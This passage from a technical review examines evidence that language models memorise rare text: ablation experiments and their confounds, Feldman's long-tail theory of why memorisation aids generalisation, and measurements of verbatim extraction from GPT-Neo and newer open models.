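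The hypothesis concerns sequences of less frequent words, but the histograms, ranks and ablation curves all sort individual words by their own frequency, whatever words come before them. Only the choice of audit queries used the frequencies of several words together. None of the experiments counted how many copies of a passage the training text contained, so they cannot separate the effect of word frequency from that of sequence duplication. Training also went through the text 30 times, so even a passage with only one copy came up 30 times.

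### A model trained with differential privacy

Song and Shmatikov also audited a next-word model trained with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without a given person's data. The training procedure achieves this by capping each person's influence on the weights and adding random noise. They trained the model on Reddit comments by 5,000 people, using a random 4% of those people in each of 300 rounds.

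The audit failed on this model, scoring close to guessing, even though the guarantee was fairly loose. Its main parameter, ε, was 4.129, which lets one person's data change the probability of a given outcome by a factor of up to about 62 (e^4.129 ≈ 62), plus a small extra allowance. In practice, the model revealed much less than this limit permits.

The model also predicted badly, with an accuracy of 15%, compared with 20% for an ordinary model trained on data from only 100 people. When the correct word was in the less frequent half of the vocabulary, the model ranked it around 3,000th out of 5,000, in both training and unseen text. For the more frequent half, the model ranked the correct word lower than its place in a list ordered by frequency. Song and Shmatikov infer that the model would almost always predict common words rather than relatively rare ones.

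Song and Shmatikov's hypothesis predicts this result, because a model that cannot retain individual texts should do badly on words it can only memorise. But the procedure also makes general patterns harder to learn when they involve words that few people use. The cap and the noise apply to everything a person contributes, and a small number of contributions does little to average out the noise. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Song and Shmatikov say it is unclear how far this model generalises.

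### Limits of the study and later work on transformers

Song and Shmatikov acknowledge that the size of the training data limits their audit. With up to 1,000 people in the Reddit data, every measure of the audit's success stayed at 0.95 or above. With 4,000 people, precision (the share of people labelled "member" who really were members) fell below 0.8, and with 10,000 people performance dropped further. They expected the method to fail on models trained on text by many tens of thousands of people, although an auditor who could inspect a model's internal values might do better. They tested only one-layer recurrent networks and expected deeper models to memorise more, but left that to later research.

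No later study appears to have repeated the 2019 ablation experiment on transformers, randomly ablating hidden units and plotting accuracy separately for frequent and rare words. The paper has been more influential for its other results. For example, *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) cites it for its auditing method and for the finding that models tend to memorise rare tokens.

Several studies have since removed random parts of transformers, but they measured something else. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed random MLP units from GPT-2, a small transformer. Its perplexity on children's stories rose from 11.5 to 102 with 30% of the units removed, to 300 with 50% and to 1,126 with 70%. They also tested whether the model could name the recipient in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop,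 and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The intact model preferred the right name in 94.8% of cases. This fell to 35.6% with 30% of the units removed, then rose to 38.2% and 47.9% as they removed more. The model tended to pick the wrong name after moderate damage and had little preference after heavy damage. Accuracy on a particular kind of word need not fall steadily as damage increases, so a comparison at a single level of ablation could mislead.

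Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, address memorisation more directly. They took 20,000 passages that the transformer Pythia-2.8B continued verbatim from a 32-token prompt, and removed 396 of the model's 1,024 attention heads at random. On average over five random selections, the model still reproduced 4,326 of the passages, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.6 to 18.3. When they instead removed 396 heads that ordinary prediction did not need, the model reproduced only 2,875 passages and its perplexity fell slightly, to 7.3. As they point out, a badly damaged model will fail to reproduce passages whatever the cause, so the fall under random removal is weak evidence about memorisation. They compared memorised passages with ordinary text and did not sort words by frequency.

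*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) contains an informal hint about frequent words. Roll, Kries and colleagues zeroed random weights in transformers of about a billion weights each and looked for symptoms of human language disorders in the output. Damage to one set of MLP weights often left only punctuation or repeated function words, such as "the" and "of". One might expect this output if damaged transformers lose rare words first. But Roll and colleagues noticed the pattern by reading samples of generated text, and did not measure how accurately the damaged models predicted rare and frequent words.

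Two other studies did separate rare from common tokens. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021), researchers removed growing shares of the weights from transformers, then trained a small classifier to predict each token's part of speech from the internal state. Accuracy barely fell for tokens that were common in the classifier's own training data until 40% of the weights were gone, even if those tokens were rare in the transformer's training text. Accuracy fell more for tokens that were rare in the classifier's data. Among these, frequency in the transformer's training text made a difference only when 70% of the weights were gone. At that point, accuracy fell most for tokens that were rare in both datasets. For most of the range, then, the apparent fragility of rare tokens came from the classifier used to measure it.

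Of the follow-ups, *Distributed Specialization* (2025) addresses the most similar question, though it uses targeted ablation. It describes ablating single units and measuring the change in loss on rare tokens in a sample of 25,088 tokens of web text. Rare tokens are defined as the least frequent 15%, after excluding extremely rare tokens, which behaved erratically. This test can find individual units that matter for rare tokens, but it does not show whether predictions of rare tokens degrade sooner than others when a transformer loses units at random.

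## What random ablation can and cannot show

Song and Shmatikov took the faster fall in accuracy on less frequent words as evidence of memorisation. But accuracy depends on the scores the model gives to competing words as well as to the right one. If a damaged model tends to predict frequent words whatever the context, its accuracy on frequent words will hold up for a reason unrelated to memorisation.

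### Falling back on frequent words

Many language models add a constant, called a bias, to each word's score. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, point out that softmax then splits the prediction into two factors:

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \propto e^{W_w \cdot \phi(\text{context})} \times e^{b_w}$$

Here $\phi$ is the hidden state, $W_w$ is the list of weights for word $w$, and $b_w$ is the word's bias. Only the left-hand factor depends on the context. If each bias equals the logarithm of the word's frequency in the training text, the right-hand factor is that frequency. A model with every hidden unit at zero would then give each word a probability equal to its frequency.

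In a text with 70,000 occurrences of "the" and 70 of some other word, the rarer word starts at a disadvantage of 1,000 to one. The hidden units have to overcome that disadvantage before the model will predict the rarer word. Ablation weakens the units' contribution but does not change the bias that creates the disadvantage.

Some trained models work roughly like this. GPT-2 adds a bias vector to the hidden state just before scoring the words, although it has no separate bias for each word. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) removed that vector and measured the KL divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies of its training text. The divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2 because the model now gave too much probability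 to rare words and too little to frequent ones. They also found that in BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, the hidden states were almost perpendicular to the bias vector before the model added it, so the shift towards frequent words came mainly from the bias and not from the hidden units.

The effect was much weaker in larger models. Removing the vector raised the divergence only to 0.34 in the medium GPT-2 and to 0.17 in the two largest. Meister and colleagues also found that their translation models learned to output word frequencies within a few hundred updates, but the final bias hardly changed during training, so the models must have stored the frequencies somewhere else.

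Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a likely place in the weights that turn the hidden state into word scores. In every model family they examined, a single direction in these weights encodes word frequency. The more the final state points that way, the more the model favours frequent words. They write the prediction as

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \propto p_{\text{freq}}(w)^{\lambda} \times L_{\text{context}}(w)$$

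where $p_{\text{freq}}$ is the word's frequency, $L_{\text{context}}$ is the support from the context, and $\lambda$ measures the reliance on frequency. With $\lambda = 1$, a word 1,000 times as frequent as another has a head start of 1,000 to one. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the head start is about 32 to one, and with $\lambda = 0$ there is none.

In their experiments, $\lambda$ fell as a coherent passage went on but stayed high when they shuffled the passage. When they joined two unrelated articles, $\lambda$ jumped at the join and then fell again. Larger models generally relied less on frequency, and in Llama-3.1-70B $\lambda$ was slightly negative. The 2024 study *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* similarly found that a model's output moves closer to the word frequencies as the model becomes less confident.

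These models were intact but had uninformative contexts, which is not quite the same as damaging a model and giving it good contexts. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) come closer to the second case in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They zeroed units in the 768-unit hidden states of a multilingual version of BERT, and could usually remove 200 to 400 without affecting the output. When errors appeared, most of the wrong words were common ones, such as "and" and "if", and after 600 to 700 units were removed the model mostly produced punctuation. The fallback explanation predicts this behaviour, although they describe the errors from inspection and give no counts by word frequency.

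The explanation requires part of the advantage of frequent words to lie outside the ablated units. If all of it lay within them, ablation would shrink it too, and shrinking every score by the same proportion would leave the ranking unchanged. Song and Shmatikov did not examine where their LSTMs stored word frequency, so the fallback is a plausible but unproven alternative explanation of their curves.

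### What the shape of the curve can reveal

Zeroing hidden units can make a rare word lose to a frequent one even if the rare word doesn't depend on any special unit. In a made-up network with ten hidden units, a frequent word scores 2 whatever the units do. The correct word is rare and gets its whole score from the units, 0.3 from each, so it scores 3 and wins. It still wins, with 2.1, after the experimenter zeroes three units, but zeroing any four lowers its score to 1.8 and the frequent word wins.

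Now suppose one unit contributes all 3 and the other nine contribute nothing. Zeroing a random share $p$ of the units removes the important one with probability $p$, so the word loses in a share $p$ of the draws.

| Source of the rare word's score | 10% zeroed | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten units, 0.3 each | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One unit, 3 in total | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
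| Ten units, 0.22 each | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of random draws in which the network still predicts the rare word (invented example).*

Accuracy on the frequent word would stay at 100%, since its score is fixed. The rare word therefore does worse in every row, but some units matter more than others only in the middle row. In the last row, the rare word starts with a score of 2.2, which gives it a very narrow lead, and removing any unit eliminates that lead. This last case may be common. In the 2019 histograms, the models gave less frequent words lower probabilities even in training text, and a narrow win counts as much towards accuracy as a wide one. The two groups of words could therefore start with similar accuracy but very different leads.

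The ablation curve has a threshold when the evidence for a word is spread over many units, and declines steadily when the evidence is concentrated in one. The shape of the curve therefore helps distinguish these cases in a way that a faster fall alone does not. Averaging over many words can hide the difference. If every word's evidence is spread out but the words have different leads, they cross their thresholds at different points, and the average may also decline steadily.

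Repeating the ablation with new random draws and recording the result for each word would help show whether the evidence for a word is spread across many units or held in one. Suppose that average accuracy is 70% with 30% of the units zeroed. If the evidence is evenly spread, the model will get the same 30% of words wrong in every draw. If each word depends on a single unit of its own, the model will get different words wrong in different draws, and each word right in about 70% of them. Real networks presumably fall between these extremes. Song and Shmatikov plot only averages over large groups of words, so the two cases would look the same in their curves.

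Untargeted damage seems to hurt rare words more than common ones, at least in small models. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) asked 27 quantized models to define 429 rare English words. Quantization saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely. At the coarsest setting, about 2.6 bits per weight, every model with fewer than two billion weights gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions than before compression. In a comparison with 100 common words, accuracy fell more on rare words in all eight models, and significantly more in six. Coarse rounding affects weights throughout the network, so rare words can suffer more even when no one has removed the specific units they depend on.

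This doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model might also store memorised information about rare words less securely. Defining a word is also a different task from predicting it. Models with more than about three billion weights mostly kept their definitions. Singh and colleagues also cite a study of larger models in which compression damaged facts about popular subjects more than facts about obscure ones.

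Even if a prediction were proven to depend on one unit, that would not prove memorisation. A unit might respond to recipes and raise the scores of "simmer" and "whisk" in any recipe, including new ones. Ablating it would damage predictions of both words, but the model would have lost a general pattern rather than a memorised sequence.

### Zero or the average

Song and Shmatikov set the ablated units to zero. Setting them to their average values could have given different curves because, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out, this leaves each component's average contribution in place.

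If a unit has an average activation of 2, an activation of 3 in the current context, and a weight of 0.5 to the word "the", it adds 1.5 to the score of "the". Zeroing the unit removes all of this. Fixing it at its average removes only 0.5, and the remaining 1 acts as a constant bias towards "the" in every context. If the averages of many units favour frequent words, mean ablation will preserve that preference and zero ablation will weaken it. If the averages work against frequent words, zero ablation will favour those words more than mean ablation does. Running both versions would show how much the gap between frequent and rare words depends on this choice.

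Neither zero nor the average is reliably the less damaging replacement value. Morcos and colleagues found that averages did more damage in their image classifiers, but *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the opposite for a language model, where the researchers had to keep more components to preserve performance when they used zero ablation.

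Pochinkov and colleagues got mixed results when they ablated 90% of the attention units in several transformers. Mistral 7B kept slightly more accuracy with averages (10.8% against 9.5% with zeros), while RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, kept slightly more with zeros (11.2% against 10.5%). Mistral's log loss, however, was slightly better with zeros. These differences are small, but the difference between two groups of words might be just as small. A sensible precaution, described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), is to run the main experiments with zeros and then repeat them with averages. Another option is to use the constant that harms the model's predictions least, as in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024).

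### Compensation by other components

Ablation can also understate what a component does, because the rest of the network may make up for its loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by comparing a component's direct contribution to the right word's score with the fall in that score after ablation. If an attention head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the network has repaired 0.3.

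Self-repair occurred on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes the network overcorrected, so that removing a helpful head raised the correct word's score.

Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair. The size of the effect depends on the value that replaces the head's output, and they show a case in which zeroing a helpful head increased the right word's score through normalisation alone.

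There is less agreement about the rest. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some units constantly counteract a signal, so removing the signal also removes their counteracting effect. They tested this on true-or-false judgements in four language models by changing the signal in steps. Of 81 units and similar components that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds more mixed causes in GPT-2 XL. When ten heads that retrieve an answer from the context were removed, compensation added 0.97 to the answer's lead. Weaker suppression by other heads supplied 0.32 of this, and a broader response from the remaining components supplied 0.51.

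*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) emphasises that a component's importance depends on which other components still work, and this complicates the interpretation of random ablation. Removing 10% of the units may do little harm because others compensate, while removing 40% may also remove the units that would have compensated. The resulting accuracy curve could therefore have a threshold even if the intact model relied on only a few units. If compensation were weaker for rare words, accuracy on them would fall faster for that reason alone.

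Most of the evidence for self-repair concerns transformers. The 2019 word-prediction model had one recurrent layer, so it had no later layers to compensate for the ablated units. Self-repair is therefore a weaker objection to the original experiment than to a repeat of it on current models.

### Missing controls

The most serious omission is an ablation curve for unseen text. Rare words are fragile either because the model has memorised their contexts or simply because they are rare. These explanations lead to different predictions for unseen text, so we cannot tell which is right without that curve.

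Song and Shmatikov had a good reason to ablate retrained models without dropout instead of the audited ones. The audited Reddit model was trained with 50% dropout, and the Reddit ablation removed at most 50% of hidden units. If dropout protects LSTMs against ablation as it protected Morcos and colleagues' image classifiers, the same test on the audited model would have shown little decline for any group of words. But the result from the retrained model does not apply directly to the audited one.

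The change of cutoff also matters. The histograms split the vocabulary at 20% and the ablation at 10%, which moved the words ranked 501 to 1,000 into the less frequent group. Under the simple form of Zipf's law, these words would make up about 30% of that group's occurrences. A good part of the faster fall could therefore come from words that showed almost no gap between training and unseen text in the histograms.

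Averaging over random sets of units can show that a model's predictions of a group of words are fragile, but not which units the model needs to reproduce a particular sequence, or whether it stored that sequence at all.

### A test that separates the explanations

A better experiment would compare rare words that the model predicts correctly in training text with rare words it predicts correctly in unseen text. The researchers would match the two groups for word frequency and for confidence (the probability of the right word and its margin over the second most probable word). They would do the same for frequent words, then ablate the same random sets of units for all four groups, over many draws.

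If the fallback on frequent words is the whole explanation, rare words should be equally fragile in both kinds of text. If memorisation adds to their fragility, those in training text should fail sooner:

| Explanation | Frequent words, training text | Frequent words, unseen text | Rare words, training text | Rare words, unseen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback only | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
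| Fallback and memorisation | 95% | 95% | 50% | 70% |

*Share of initially correct predictions that survive the ablation of 30% of the units (invented figures).*

A further version could enlarge the surviving activations to make up for the missing ones, as dropout normally does during training. In the ten-unit network, zeroing four units leaves the rare word with a score of 1.8. Dividing by 0.6, the share of units remaining, restores its score to 3, which is the highest score again. Rescaling can't help a word that depends on a single unit if that unit is zeroed, because no activation is left to enlarge.

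The main practical difficulty is collecting enough correct predictions of rare words. The Reddit model's top choice was usually a frequent word, so the researchers would need a lot of text. They could also measure changes in the right word's probability, even when it isn't the top choice. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) measured changes in probability for an LSTM, comparing the effects of ablating selected units and random ones on 100 batches of unseen text, each 1,000 tokens long.

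Matching the groups for confidence would not remove every difference between them. The rare words that a model predicts correctly in unseen text may come mostly from set phrases, such as "Angeles" after "Los". The training examples should include a similar share of such phrases, or the comparison will partly measure how robust predictions of set phrases are to ablation.

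## Why storing rare cases can lower prediction error

Apart from the ablation results, there is a theoretical reason to expect models to memorise rare text. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that for some kinds of data, storing rare training examples lowers the error on new examples as well as on the stored ones. On the traditional view of overfitting, storing a passage lowers the loss on that passage but doesn't improve predictions on new text and may worsen them.

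### A case that appears only once

Feldman treats data as a mixture of many groups of similar examples, called subpopulations. In text, a subpopulation might be sentences about one small town. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so some have exactly one example in the training data, called a singleton.

Suppose that a training set has 50,000 examples. Half of all data comes from 25,000 recurring groups, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000, and the other half consists of oddities so rare that none is likely to recur. The training set will contain about 9,200 examples that are the only ones from their recurring group, and about 25,000 oddities. The learner can't tell the two kinds apart, because each example has appeared once, so each has a 27% chance of coming from a recurring group. Storing an example carries no penalty in Feldman's model, so the learner does best to store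 all 34,200, even though nearly three-quarters of them will be useless.

### The cost of not fitting a singleton

In the simplest version of the theory, every example in a group has the same label, and the learner has to predict the labels of new examples. Its error then satisfies

$$\text{err}(A) \ \ge\ \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[m_1]$$

Here $\text{err}(A)$ is the expected error of the learner $A$ on new examples, and $\text{opt}$ is the lowest expected error that any learner could achieve with the same amount of data. The number of singletons that the trained model gets wrong is $m_1$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, in this case over possible training sets. The remaining factor, $\tau_1$, is the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once:

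$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen group. The expression $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ is proportional to the chance that the group appears exactly once in training. The extra $\alpha$ in the numerator is the chance that a new example comes from the same group. If the model gets the group's one training example wrong, it will also get the new example wrong.

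Feldman calculates the excess error from guessing the labels of singletons when group frequencies follow Zipf's law, with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons, and $\tau_1$ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten equally likely labels, a learner that guesses gets 90% of the singletons wrong, so its excess error is 8,500 × 0.9 × 0.47/50,000, or about 7 percentage points.

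The table compares this with two invented distributions:

| Source of the 50,000 training examples | Singletons | Cost of each one the model gets wrong | Excess error from guessing on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 groups that follow Zipf's law | 8,500 | 1 in 106,000 | 7 percentage points |
| 1,000 equally common groups | Practically none | 1 in 1,000 | Practically none |
| Half from 1,000 common groups, half from 10 billion oddities | 25,000 | 1 in 20 billion | 0.0001 percentage points |

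In the second row, each group has about 50 examples, so the learner can predict any one example from the others in its group without memorising it. The third row has far more singletons than the first, but ignoring them barely raises the error. A long tail therefore makes memorisation worthwhile only if a substantial part of the data comes from groups with frequencies near $1/n$. Such groups appear about once in training but are still common enough to affect the error on new data.

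Wrong labels reduce the benefit of storage but need not eliminate it. If noise replaces 20% of labels with random ones, the error added by not fitting a singleton is still at least 80% of what it would be without noise. More importantly, storage helps only if the stored example improves predictions on others in its group. A stored sentence about a village festival may help a model predict other sentences about that festival, but a stored phone number helps only if the same number appears again. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model may also benefit from combining rare cases it has memorised.

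Feldman's groups are made up of examples, not words. A rare word often signals a rare subject, which gives Song and Shmatikov's hypothesis some support. But "My sister keeps the cold door under her left book" is probably the only sentence of its kind, although all its words are common. Under Feldman's theory, a learner has the same reason to store that sentence as one full of rare words, so word frequency is only a rough guide to what is worth storing.

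Feldman's bound on private learning also shows how much differential privacy can limit a model such as Song and Shmatikov's. Suppose the next word in one person's text could be any of 5,000, all equally likely given everyone else's text. A model with their ε of 4.129 can then predict the right word with an average probability of at most about 62/5,000, or 1.2%, plus a small allowance.

### Evidence from images and an extension to text

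In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% samples of the training data and scored each image's counterfactual memorisation by how much training on the image raised the chance of labelling it correctly. On ImageNet, about 32% of training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing these images from the training data lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

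They also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image clearly raised accuracy on a test image of the same class. Of the 1,462 different test images in these pairs, 1,298 were paired with only one training image, as the theory predicts for groups with a single representative. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so they partly reflect how the datasets were put together. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of these showed similar-looking images from different series. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to check the theory on language tasks.

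Feldman's theory is about storing labels, but a language model can store whole passages. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, therefore extended the argument to predicting the next symbol. In their model, each group has its own random string of $d$ zeros and ones. A training example is the beginning of one group's string, cut off at a random point, and the test asks for the next symbol after another random beginning. A learner with one example from a group doesn't know which position the test will ask about, so it has to keep nearly the whole example. For a learner whose error is within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, the model must contain at least

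$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\bigl(1 - h(2\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

bits of information about the example, where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. If $d$ is 999, an average example has 500 symbols, and a learner within one percentage point of the best error must store about 429 bits.

This is close to verbatim memorisation, and it follows from the accuracy requirement alone. However, the strings are random and the groups independent, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is a major simplification for natural language. In real text, general patterns predict much of any passage, so a model should need to store less. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also states that it is unclear how well such theoretical settings represent typical datasets.

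### The singleton rate

Singletons also indicate how much a learner has yet to see. A rule that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next item will be of a new kind as roughly the share of items so far that are the only one of their kind. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook are each the only one of their species, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. In Feldman's Zipf example, singletons make up 17% of the training data, so about 17% of new examples come from groups that the learner has never seen. Even the best learner must guess on these, and with ten labels it gets about 15% of all new examples wrong.

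Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this rule to estimate how often language models make false statements. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no general pattern can predict. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

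$$\text{err} \ \ge\ \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E|$ is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model produces answers to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$ with how often those answers occur in the text it is learning to imitate.

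If 20% of 100 million training examples are singletons and the model is perfectly calibrated, the lower bound on its error is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated learner can keep its error to about 20.1%, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error a calibrated model can achieve.

A model could perfectly store every fact that appeared once in its training data and still have this error rate, because the singleton rate estimates how often the model will be asked about facts that were not in that data. For arbitrary facts, storage is the only way to get the answer right, and a model can store only the facts it was trained on. The bound applies to base models, which have not yet had the later training that can teach them to output "I don't know". A model that always outputs "I don't know" avoids the errors but is no longer calibrated in this sense.

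### Frequent exceptions

One tradition in linguistics predicts almost the opposite. Speakers have to remember "went", because no rule turns "go" into it, but they can form the past tense of an unfamiliar verb by adding "-ed". If irregular forms tend to be frequent, then the forms that speakers store also tend to be frequent.

Wu, Cotterell and O'Donnell (2019), in *Morphological Irregularity Correlates with Frequency*, tested this link in 28 languages. They trained models on each language with all forms of certain words left out, then measured the probability $P$ that a model gave to the correct form of a missing word. They scored irregularity as $-\log[P/(1-P)]$, so higher scores mean greater irregularity. With natural logarithms, a form with a probability of 0.99 scores −4.6, and one with a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9. More frequent words tended to be more irregular, especially when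 the researchers averaged over all forms of a word, although they note that other linguists have questioned the relationship. *On the Diachronic Stability of Irregularity in Inflectional Morphology* (2018) offers a conjecture that may explain it: irregular forms survive over generations only if they are frequent or resemble frequent irregular forms.

Speakers may also store frequent phrases that they could build from rules. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, looked for signs of such storage in four transformers trained on text. They trained a classifier to recognise the preposition "up" from a model's internal state and applied it to phrases such as "pick up". The more frequent the phrase, the less its "up" resembled the ordinary preposition. They conclude that the models represent frequent phrases as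 wholes, though having a distinctive internal state for a phrase is not the same as storing a passage of training text.

*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) applies the linguistic view to neural networks more generally, arguing that a network does best to treat very frequent words as special cases, whereas rarer words force it to form abstractions. The researchers present this as a belief, and their method cannot test it because it compares words that occur in only one half of the training sentences with words that occur only in the other half. A word found in ten sentences has about one chance in 1,000 of falling entirely within a given half, so very frequent words never qualify.

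Feldman's theory is consistent with both predictions. The full version of the bound also counts cases that appear more than once, and getting a case wrong adds more error the more often the case appears. In the Zipf example, the added error is 0.47/50,000 for a case that appears once, about 1.1/50,000 for one that appears twice, and about 9/50,000 for one that appears ten times. An exception such as "went" is therefore worth storing because it recurs. A birthday mentioned in a single obituary is worth storing because nothing else in the data predicts it and it might come up again. A regular past tense does not need to be stored, even if the verb is rare.

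The two views also imply different meanings of "memorised". If someone deletes one sentence containing "went", a model will still learn the word from thousands of others, so by Feldman's definition it has not memorised that sentence. "Went" becomes hard to predict only when Wu and colleagues leave out every form of "go". Song and Shmatikov's claim about rare words concerns particular sequences, so it is compatible with a model that stores frequent exceptions. But such a model would complicate the other half of their hypothesis, that models rely on general patterns for frequent words.

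### No prediction about hidden units

Song and Shmatikov also concluded that predictions of less frequent words depend more on specific hidden units. Feldman's theory does not support this, because it relates training data to errors without describing how the model stores anything. Feldman shows that the argument can apply both to nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store each training example separately, and to linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of an input's features. A linear classifier can fit one example by changing many weights and another, equally well, by changing only one. Training it on an example adds a multiple of that example's features to the weights, so an example with 1,000 non-zero features changes 1,000 weights, all of which may also affect other inputs. If an example has only one non-zero feature, and no other example shares it, training changes a single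 weight that affects no other example.

The lower bounds of Brown and colleagues likewise hold for every learning algorithm and type of model, so they set a minimum on how much a model stores but do not specify where it is stored. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) addresses only whether memorisation is necessary and explicitly leaves aside how networks encode their training data.

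One experiment by Feldman and Zhang gives some evidence about where in a network memorisation occurs. They took a ResNet-50 trained on all of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and retrained only its last layer on random samples of the data. Only 38 training images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network on each sample. Most of the memorisation must therefore occur before the last layer, but the experiment did not show in which of the other 49 layers, and it did not examine individual units.

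## Repeated text and rare text in what trained models reproduce

Feldman's theory predicts when storing a passage lowers a model's error. Researchers test trained models for verbatim memorisation to find out which passages they actually store.

### Prompting a model with its own training text

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, ran this test about a million times on GPT-Neo, a family of four transformers with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. GPT-Neo was trained on The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages and code. Because The Pile is public, the researchers could count the copies of any passage in it. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) of passages up to 500 tokens long, and let it output its most probable token at each step. They counted a passage as extractable if the model produced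 those last 50 tokens exactly.

A random sample would contain hardly any passages with hundreds of copies, so Carlini and colleagues drew 1,000 passages for each narrow band of copy counts, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861. This sample shows how extraction changes with the number of copies, but its averages greatly overstate how much of the training data a model can reproduce.

The share of training passages that models reproduced rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, prompt length and the number of copies in the training data. Each tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to that share. The largest model reproduced 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt, so a test with short prompts misses much of what a model has stored. Models rarely reproduced passages with few copies, but the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of those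 with 100 copies when given a 150-token prompt.

To check whether larger models reproduce more text simply because they are better at predicting it, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which has models of similar sizes but different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Many of GPT-2's successes were number sequences and common phrases, though a few were probably also in its training data. On randomly chosen passages of 1,000 tokens, the largest GPT-Neo completed 7% and the largest GPT-2 completed 2%.

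### Exceptions in both directions

The largest GPT-Neo reproduced some passages that appeared only two or three times in its training data. One was a list of labels in computer code, "groupby4_map", "groupby4_map_skew" and so on, where the model mostly had to continue the numbering. Another, which appeared three times, began with a notice from a consulting firm's website, but the model only had to supply the ending, a boilerplate equal-opportunity statement.

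The same model also failed to reproduce some passages with thousands of copies. Most of these failures were near misses. In one version of the Apache software licence, with 5,526 copies, the model put the line breaks and comment marks in different places. In a catalogue entry for the painter J. M. W. Turner, with 3,030 copies, it got only the identification number wrong. The failure was clearer on a page about hiring rubbish containers, with 5,652 copies, where the model made up its own list of questions for customers.

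Some of these errors come from the test. If the training data contains several versions of a text, the model may continue with a different version from the one the researchers expected. For passages with 100 copies in the training data, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% occurred somewhere in that data.

### Measurements on newer models

Most developers keep their training data secret, so researchers can count copies of a passage only for the few models whose data is public. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) indexed the full training data of Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed text, and OLMo 3 32B, trained on about six trillion tokens. They also tested DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further, mostly on Danish.

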